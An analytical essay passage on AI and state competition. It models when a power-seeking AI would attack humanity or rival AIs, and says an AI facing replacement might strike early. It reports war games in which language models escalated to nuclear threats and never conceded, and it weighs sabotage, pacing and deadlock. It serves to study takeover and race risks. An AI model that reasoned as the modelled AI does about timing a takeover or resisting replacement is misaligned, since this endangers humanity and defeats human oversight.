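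If the number of AIs grows only 1.5-fold a year, the AI should wait about six and a half years, until it is certain to defeat humanity. By then there are about 15 AIs, so its chance of final victory is 6.8 percent. Waiting longer would only add rivals. The AI might prefer a faster plan with worse odds against humanity. If that plan's chance of success triples every year but never exceeds 50 percent, it reaches that limit after about three and a half years, when there are only about four AIs. The AI's chance of final victory would then be almost 12 percent.

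An AI could also try to slow down the arrival of rivals. Suppose its own chance grows 1.5-fold a year while the number of AIs doubles, so it would normally attack at once. If after three years it could cut the growth of rivals to 1.2-fold a year, but halved its own chance by doing so, it could eventually reach a 2 percent chance of final victory, twice what it had at the start. If the slowdown came after six years, its chance of final victory would never get back to 1 percent, even if slowing its rivals did not reduce its own chance at all.

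In the model, weak AIs have the most reason to attack early. This is its most encouraging part, because humans would see a series of failed attacks before any AI was strong enough to succeed, and could improve their defences. An old AI that expects its developers to replace it with a version that has different goals might also attack early, because waiting would leave it with nothing.

But the model assumes that every AI values only total victory. Suppose an AI could get 3 percent of what it wants by cooperating with humans. It would then have no reason to attack for a 1 percent chance of getting everything, or for a 2.4 percent chance three years later. Like a laggard that finds defeat tolerable, it would have something to lose. The model is also no evidence that real AI systems would pursue a single goal this relentlessly.

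### What models did when they faced defeat

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in a crisis between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the aggressive actions from just above 0 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The player who chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game outright.

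Nine games had no stated deadline, and GPT-5.2 played cautiously without one. It lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models, and its highest-scoring action in a typical game without a deadline was a nuclear threat, scored at 175. Twelve games had a deadline, after which the player that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games against other models, and its highest-scoring action in a typical deadline game scored 900, above the level at which players threaten an all-out nuclear strike.

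In one of these games, Claude was far ahead with one turn left before the deadline. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness and expected at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won the game. A leader that judges a rival by how the rival behaved when it still had time may badly underestimate what the rival will do when time is running out.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne's program sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950, the first of which was a large nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets. It was willing to take an enormous risk, but it did not choose all-out war.

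The deadline seems to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than losing did, perhaps because a player that can still recover later has less reason to risk everything now. GPT-5.2 was also losing in the games without a deadline, so losing was not enough to cause the change. In one of those games, which it played against itself, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The models may also have gambled partly to avoid a loss. Payne reported in an earlier paper that prospect theory emerges in large language models, which is plausible because they learn from human writing.

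Even the effect of the deadline is uncertain. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, such as a threat to a regime's survival or a fear that the enemy would strike first, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. The rules also reward escalation, because the player who makes the more extreme threat gains territory and no player suffers from the destruction afterwards. A losing model may therefore make an extreme threat just because it is a good way to win under these rules.

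Payne also included games about a rising and a declining power, and found preventive reasoning in all of them. Playing the declining side, Claude wrote that it "cannot afford to appear weak". But the instructions had told the players which power was rising and that the opportunity might not come again. The games therefore show that a model can follow the logic of preventive attack, but not that it would think of it unprompted.

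In 21 games, the models never chose any of the eight concessions on Payne's list, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Players that never concede can't reach the kind of bargain that would have prevented the fight in the earlier example. However, the sample is small, and all three companies have since released newer models.

A different set of simulations gave a less alarming result. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four exercises, including a dispute over Greenland and the response to a wildfire. The choices were economic, political and security measures, graded by severity. In the exercises with two rounds, the students and every model chose more severe measures in the second round. GPT-5.2, which changed sharply under Payne's deadlines, was comparatively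 stable.

The models mostly justified these measures as promoting stability and cooperation and reducing risk, even as the measures became harsher. GPT-5.2's description of its nuclear campaign as limited is a more extreme example. Anyone who relies on an AI adviser in a crisis should therefore examine its recommendations as well as the reasons it gives for them.

### What holds competitors back

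Fear of retaliation is the most obvious restraint, but it didn't work well in Payne's games. After a player took a nuclear-level action, the opponent became less aggressive only 25 percent of the time. Human leaders have so far been much more careful with nuclear weapons, and they risk more than losing a game.

A laggard with nuclear weapons could also expect to survive losing the AI race. If it can still threaten terrible damage to a leader with superintelligence, the leader can't take whatever it wants. The laggard then expects to keep more if it loses, which makes an attack less attractive. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could remove this protection by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence reliable. Fearon disagrees in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According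 to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

If Fearon is right, a laggard with nuclear weapons has less to fear than it may think, but it might not believe this in a crisis. A state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to use them quickly, and one that is losing ground may be tempted to let a machine decide when to launch.

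A laggard considering an attack also has to consider how much it would achieve. Alder, the leading laboratory in the earlier example, is twelve months ahead of Cedar. If an attack delays Alder by six months, Cedar is still six months behind and now has an angry opponent. To take the lead, Cedar would have to attack again, and Alder would be better prepared. Sabotage makes more sense for a laggard that is close behind, because even a short delay could put it in front.

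Fear of a shared disaster can motivate an attack. A state that expects its rival to lose control of a superintelligence has a reason to stop the project even if it doesn't care who wins the race. But the same fear can also hold competitors back from both attacking and racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China and finds that shared risks can make cooperation possible.

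According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, great powers that feared being subjugated have sometimes started preventive wars. The essay recommends keeping the peace through restraint and resilience rather than relying on threats of sabotage. A state that can withstand a rival's progress has less reason to fear that it will lose its independence.

### Sharing discoveries instead of paying

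A leader could also give a laggard a reason to stop racing. The simplest way would be to pay it, but *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why payments fail. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, its lead grows while the laggard holds back. Once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal.

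They suggest that the leader should instead share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue the most dangerous technology. This can work because the laggard can resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement.

Suppose Cedar is 24 points behind Alder, which gains 2 points a month, and Cedar can mount a serious challenge only if the gap is no more than 30 points. If Cedar stops its research in return for monthly payments, it will be 32 points behind after four months, and Alder can stop paying. If Alder instead shares 2 points' worth of discoveries every month, the gap stays at 24. If Alder then stops sharing, Cedar will be only 26 points behind a month later and can resume the race. Alder knows this, so it has a reason to keep sharing.

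Sharing also saves the laggard money on discoveries the leader has already made, and the laggard can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes because the leader has already tested the technology. With less pressure from behind, the leader can take more time before it deploys something risky.

Stafford and Trager found that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind can't credibly threaten to resume racing, so the leader has no reason to share, while one that is very close may prefer to try to win. When early advances in AI bring little benefit, however, the leader can also persuade a laggard that is far behind to stay out.

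Their model is about preventing a race, but the same idea could also keep the declining leader from attacking. The leader attacked because its chance of winning a fight was going to fall from 70 to 60 percent. If the rising rival shared enough to keep that chance at 70 percent, it would still have to offer the leader half the prize next year, so the leader could trust the deal. The rival would give up the superiority it expected to gain, but it would avoid a fight that is worth only 0.1 to it.

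Cheating is a serious worry because the leader could hide its best discoveries and the laggard could work on the forbidden technology in secret. Stafford and Trager show that sharing can still work when neither side can check the other perfectly, partly because a leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it. Deciding how much sharing is enough is also hard, since nobody can measure real research in points as in the example. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

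The closest historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. By Stafford and Trager's count, about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Civilian help isn't the only reason, because many of the countries that held back had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Critics worry that the help spread knowledge useful for making weapons, which would be an even bigger problem in AI if the same discoveries improve both safe and dangerous systems.

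Stafford and Trager think civilian help may have influenced Ukraine, among other countries. Ukraine's experience also shows the risk of giving up too much. In the 1990s it handed over the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, partly in return for Russia's promise to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. A laggard in AI that agreed to hold back would be wise to keep its chips and researchers.

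## When does competition end in deadlock instead of a winner?

A laggard that keeps its chips and researchers may never take the lead, but it may be able to stop anyone else from winning. If every competitor can do that, and none can safely move ahead, the competition ends in deadlock. This can happen because everyone's defences are ready before anyone can attack, because each competitor can wreck what the others are building, or because all of them fear the same disaster.

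### Defences that are ready in time

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled a contest between AI systems that seek power for themselves. The leading AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival prepares a defence that would stop any attack. Let $A$ be the time an attack takes to prepare, $D$ the time a defence takes, and $L$ the laggard's lag. The leader wins if

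$$A<L+D$$

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. If the laggard is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35, five days too late, so only the leader is left. If the laggard is 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25, so the attack fails and the two end in a standoff.

Nobody knows these times exactly. If each of the three follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 days, the leader wins 83 percent of the time when the average lag is 15 days and 17 percent when it is 5 days.

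AI companies are usually months apart. If an attack took 30 days, a company three months behind would lose however quickly it could defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a similar example, in which the lag is months and attacks and defences take days. Using probabilities they chose for the example, they get at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give a reason why defence could take longer than attack. In cybersecurity, attackers have the advantage as long as both sides put in little effort. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender finds the attacker's flaw only 1 percent of the time. A defender that can find and fix 95 of the flaws will stop that attacker 95 percent of the time. They therefore favour tools that find and patch flaws automatically, which would give defenders a head start. In the example with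 a lag of 15 days, a head start of six days is enough to turn a defeat into a standoff.

The model leaves out how much stronger the leader is. Bostrom argued that if progress starts slowly and then speeds up, a leader six months ahead could reach strong superintelligence before its rival's progress sped up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that this makes no difference, but only because a finished defence in their model stops every attack, however capable the attacker. In reality, a defence that works today may fail against an AI five times as capable, so the standoff becomes a lasting deadlock only if the defences keep improving too.

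### Who would dare to attack?

In a second version of the model, the laggard may attack as well. Its attack succeeds only if

$$L+A<D$$

where $D$ is now the time the leader needs to defend itself. With 30 days to attack and 20 to defend, this is impossible. If a defence took 40 days and the lag were 5, the laggard could strike on day 35, before the leader's defences were ready. But the leader could have struck on day 30, and a laggard that spent its time preparing an attack would have no defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a laggard is unlikely to attack unless it is very confident that the leader won't.

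An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a similar reason to hold back. Suppose one AI leads by 15 days, but each thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. An attack succeeds only if the attacker is ahead, so each AI gives itself a 50% chance of success, whereas an AI that knew it was ahead would be certain to win. Each also has more reason to build a defence, because its rival may be about to attack.

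Additional rivals make a single winner even less likely. If one rival is 15 days behind the leader and another is 5 days behind, the leader can disable only the one that is 15 days behind. If preparing two attacks at once takes 40 days instead of 30, both rivals survive.

Whether the leader should attack also depends on how much it would lose by failing. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader and leaving its rival alone is worth 0.5. If a failed attack leaves the leader with 0.4, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 17 percent, but if failure leaves it with nothing, the chance has to be above 50 percent.

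Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AI systems unsure of their position. Their model assumes that the AIs can't bargain, since a leader could accept a concession and still attack later. If AI systems could make binding agreements, uncertainty might do more harm than good, because private information is one of Fearon's two main reasons why rivals fail to reach a bargain.

### The threat of sabotage

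A laggard that can't defend itself in time may still be able to stop the leader from finishing its system. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deadlock in which no state tries to dominate the others through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage such a project by cyberattack or by destroying its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. The rivals have the same motive as any preventive attacker, but they don't have to carry out the sabotage if the threat of it works.

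Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 1 to the leader, holding back is worth 0.5, and being stopped by sabotage is worth 0.1. The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if it expects to be stopped at least 56 percent of the time. To stop it, rivals have to notice the project in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each step has an 80 percent chance given that the previous one has happened, sabotage stops the leader only 51 percent of the time, so the leader goes ahead.

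Timing matters more for sabotage than for nuclear deterrence. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate with its surviving missiles, but sabotage may come too late if the rival has already finished its system.

Rivals may also be unwilling to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. It cites RAND's Burdette and Demelash on this point, as well as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late.

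One reply is that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But a state that waited for such clear evidence would have little time left to act.

Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and cites several writers with different views. They include the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who wrote a commentary on the proposal, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. In October 2026, both the willingness to attack and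 the ability to do so were still disputed.

The strongest argument for taking the threat of attack seriously is that rivals could probably detect a project to build superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state could hardly hide such a project, because rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. They expect a rival to consider a limited attack, perhaps with conventional weapons, in the hope of avoiding all-out war. They also point to a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

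Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader may fail to win however good its security is. Rivals can steal its research and keep up if its security is poor, but good security gives them more reason to attack, and gathering the whole project in one guarded place makes it easier to destroy.

A threat of sabotage is more believable against a huge, years-long project than against a sudden advance made in data centres that already serve ordinary customers. Rivals might not recognise the advance in time, and destroying those data centres would be harder to present as a limited response.

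### A leader that lets its rival catch up

Competitors may also hold back because continuing is dangerous for all of them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction $g$ of full speed. There is no danger until a firm gets ahead of safety research, after which a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

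Let $\lambda$ be the hazard rate of that disaster. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a yearly rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$. If both keep exactly to the pace of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow more slowly, at $g(\alpha-\beta)$, but with no risk of the disaster.

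Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety research, discount future money at rate $r$, and face the same hazard however far they get ahead of safety. The value of all future profits, as a multiple of current yearly profits, is then

$$\text{Pacing: }\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

$$\text{Racing: }\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger:

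$$r-g(\alpha-\beta)\le r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)$$

This simplifies to

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, joint pacing can't last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by going at full speed.

Racing together stops being an equilibrium only at a higher hazard. A leader that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. It gains by slowing down if the hazard $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$.

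For example, suppose full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, safety research moves at half speed, and the discount rate is 15 percent. The two limits are then 5 and 10 percent a year.

| Hazard rate | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 7% a year | 8.3 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
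| 12% a year | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

At 7 percent, both firms would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. The last column compares these two patterns, in which each firm responds only to the current positions. If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

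When one firm is ahead, pacing requires the leader to slow down or stop while the firm behind races to catch up. The leader gives up its advantage because the rival will then hold back too. If the rival would keep racing even after drawing level, the leader gains nothing by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing.

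The firms also have to stop early enough. If they are already ahead of safety research, they must wait for it to catch up while the danger continues. In the example above, with a hazard of 7 percent, two evenly matched firms prefer waiting only if safety research will catch up within about 20 months. Otherwise, they prefer to keep racing and accept the risk.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because pacing then reduces growth less. If that research moved at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the two limits would fall to 2 and 4 percent, and a 7 percent hazard would rule out joint racing.

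### When rivals hide their progress

So far, each firm has seen what the other was doing. A delay between developing a system and deploying it lets a firm build a lead in secret, but this matters only at some levels of danger.

Pacing fails with or without secrecy when the hazard is below the lower limit, and it can survive any delay when the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the two limits, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers used above, a hazard of 7 percent allows a delay of up to 4.7 years, 5.5 percent allows about one year, and 5.1 percent allows less than two and a half months. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

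Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress before deployment. They name METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, as an example.

This fits some proposals that companies and their employees made in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back international work on tools for pacing AI development. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

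Letting evaluators in is a much smaller commitment than slowing down. It would help most if the companies already wanted to slow down and distrust was the main obstacle. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company might also gain from a slowdown that keeps new competitors out, so its support for one is weak evidence that it expects a disaster.

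If American companies alone slowed down, Chinese laboratories would be in the position of the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which races until it has caught up. The deadlock would then hold only if the Chinese laboratories stopped too.

In the model, a firm that gets ahead earns more but never gains the power to shut its rival down for good. The results therefore apply better to companies competing for customers than to states that fear a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

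### Would states agree to stop?

Roussel and colleagues address that fear directly by comparing the cost of a catastrophe with the advantage of winning. Their formulas give the following results for a winner-take-all prize and the uncertainty of 0.1 used earlier, with the cost of a catastrophe expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

| Evenly matched states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
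|---|---|
| Below 1.6: both race | Below 1.4: both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Above 8.9: both pause | Above 3.6: both pause |

A clear lead can make a joint pause easier or harder to reach, depending on the cost. At a cost of 5, evenly matched states need to trust each other in order to pause, while a state ahead by 0.2 pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. At a cost of 3, evenly matched states could pause together, but a laggard facing a clear leader would race.

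Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of a catastrophe is growing, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in 2023 and to new government AI safety institutes. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

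Public concern and safety institutes are only indirect evidence of what a government would do in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In Roussel and colleagues' model, even a successful moratorium wouldn't be a permanent deadlock, because one side eventually wins.

Katzke and Futerman make the stronger claim that the usual reasons for racing are reasons not to race. They adopt two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

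If both assumptions are true, a state that races invites an attack from rivals who fear for their survival. It may also lose control of a system stronger than any army. To give such a sudden advantage, the system would probably have to improve very rapidly, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. If the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country, which could end its democracy.

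Because racing is so dangerous, Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs, with the state's own listed first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability $p$, holding back is worth $10p$ to the state and racing is worth $2p+(1-p)$. The state should hold back if $p$ is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent, so monitoring could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

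The low figure depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a state thought it could probably avoid the dangers and put that payoff at 9, it would hold back only if it were at least 50 percent sure that its rival would too. At any payoff above 10, it would race even if its rival were certain to hold back. People who favour racing would probably accept the logic but dispute the payoff of 2.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will go ahead. An agreement helps only if it makes a Chinese project unlikely enough.

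States might not accept the inspections needed to check such an agreement, because they often refuse arms control when inspections would reveal other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to control than AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. This may be too optimistic, because companies train their best models for ordinary customers in the same data centres, and that work could produce a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the agreement harder to check.

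### What would break each deadlock?

A deadlock that depends on defence breaks when attacks become faster or the leader pulls further ahead. If a rival is 5 days behind and needs 20 days to build its defence, it is protected 25 days after the leader starts, so cutting the leader's attack time from 30 days to 24 is enough to produce a winner. Alliances that weaken each new leader could prolong the deadlock, but only if the allies notice in time that the lead has changed.

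A deadlock based on sabotage ends when the leader can protect its project, for example by spreading it over many hidden sites or by getting close to the finish before anyone notices. It also ends if rivals believe that the leader would share its gains or could never succeed, since they would have less reason to attack. But if the leader is close to making its data centres safe, its rivals may attack while they still can.

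A breakthrough in safety can break a deadlock based on shared danger. If Alder discovers how to control a superintelligence and keeps the method secret, it no longer has a reason to wait, while Birch and Cedar still do. A competitor that falsely believes the problem is solved, or a new one that thinks the danger is exaggerated, would have the same effect.

Measures that support one kind of deadlock can weaken another. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see each other's hidden progress, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AI systems to be unsure who is ahead. Spreading data centres over many sites protects them against sabotage but makes a moratorium harder to verify. A lucky breakthrough can threaten all three kinds of deadlock, because it can lengthen the leader's head start, come too quickly for its rivals' sabotage plans to work, or make the danger seem worth accepting.

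### Is deadlock safer than a single winner?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several surviving superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. A single winner would give humanity a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survived, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

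If each of ten surviving AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent. But developers who use similar methods may make the same mistake. If the ten AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is still only 10 percent. And one aligned AI among ten may not be strong enough to protect anyone.

The opposite view is that continued competition is the danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and that a single gamble on one winner might be safer if such wars were likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI systems that don't try to gain power may lose influence to those that do, so even aligned systems might not stay aligned while competing with misaligned ones.

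Whether a deadlock is safer than a single winner depends heavily on how likely that winner is to be safe. Suppose a deadlock carries a 1 percent risk of a catastrophic war every year. The total risk reaches 10 percent after ten and a half years, so a deadlock lasting longer than that would be more dangerous than a single winner that was 90 percent likely to be safe. If the winner were only 10 percent likely to be safe, the deadlock would take 229 years to become as dangerous.

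Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument is about what happens once power-seeking systems exist. In a deadlock before anyone has built a superintelligence, humans would still be in control and could use the time for safety research. Such a deadlock would also avoid giving one government or company the concentrated power that Katzke and Futerman fear. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that adding AI projects would make humanity safer overall, because more projects would make it harder for humans to agree never to build power-seeking systems, even though they would also make several survivors more likely.
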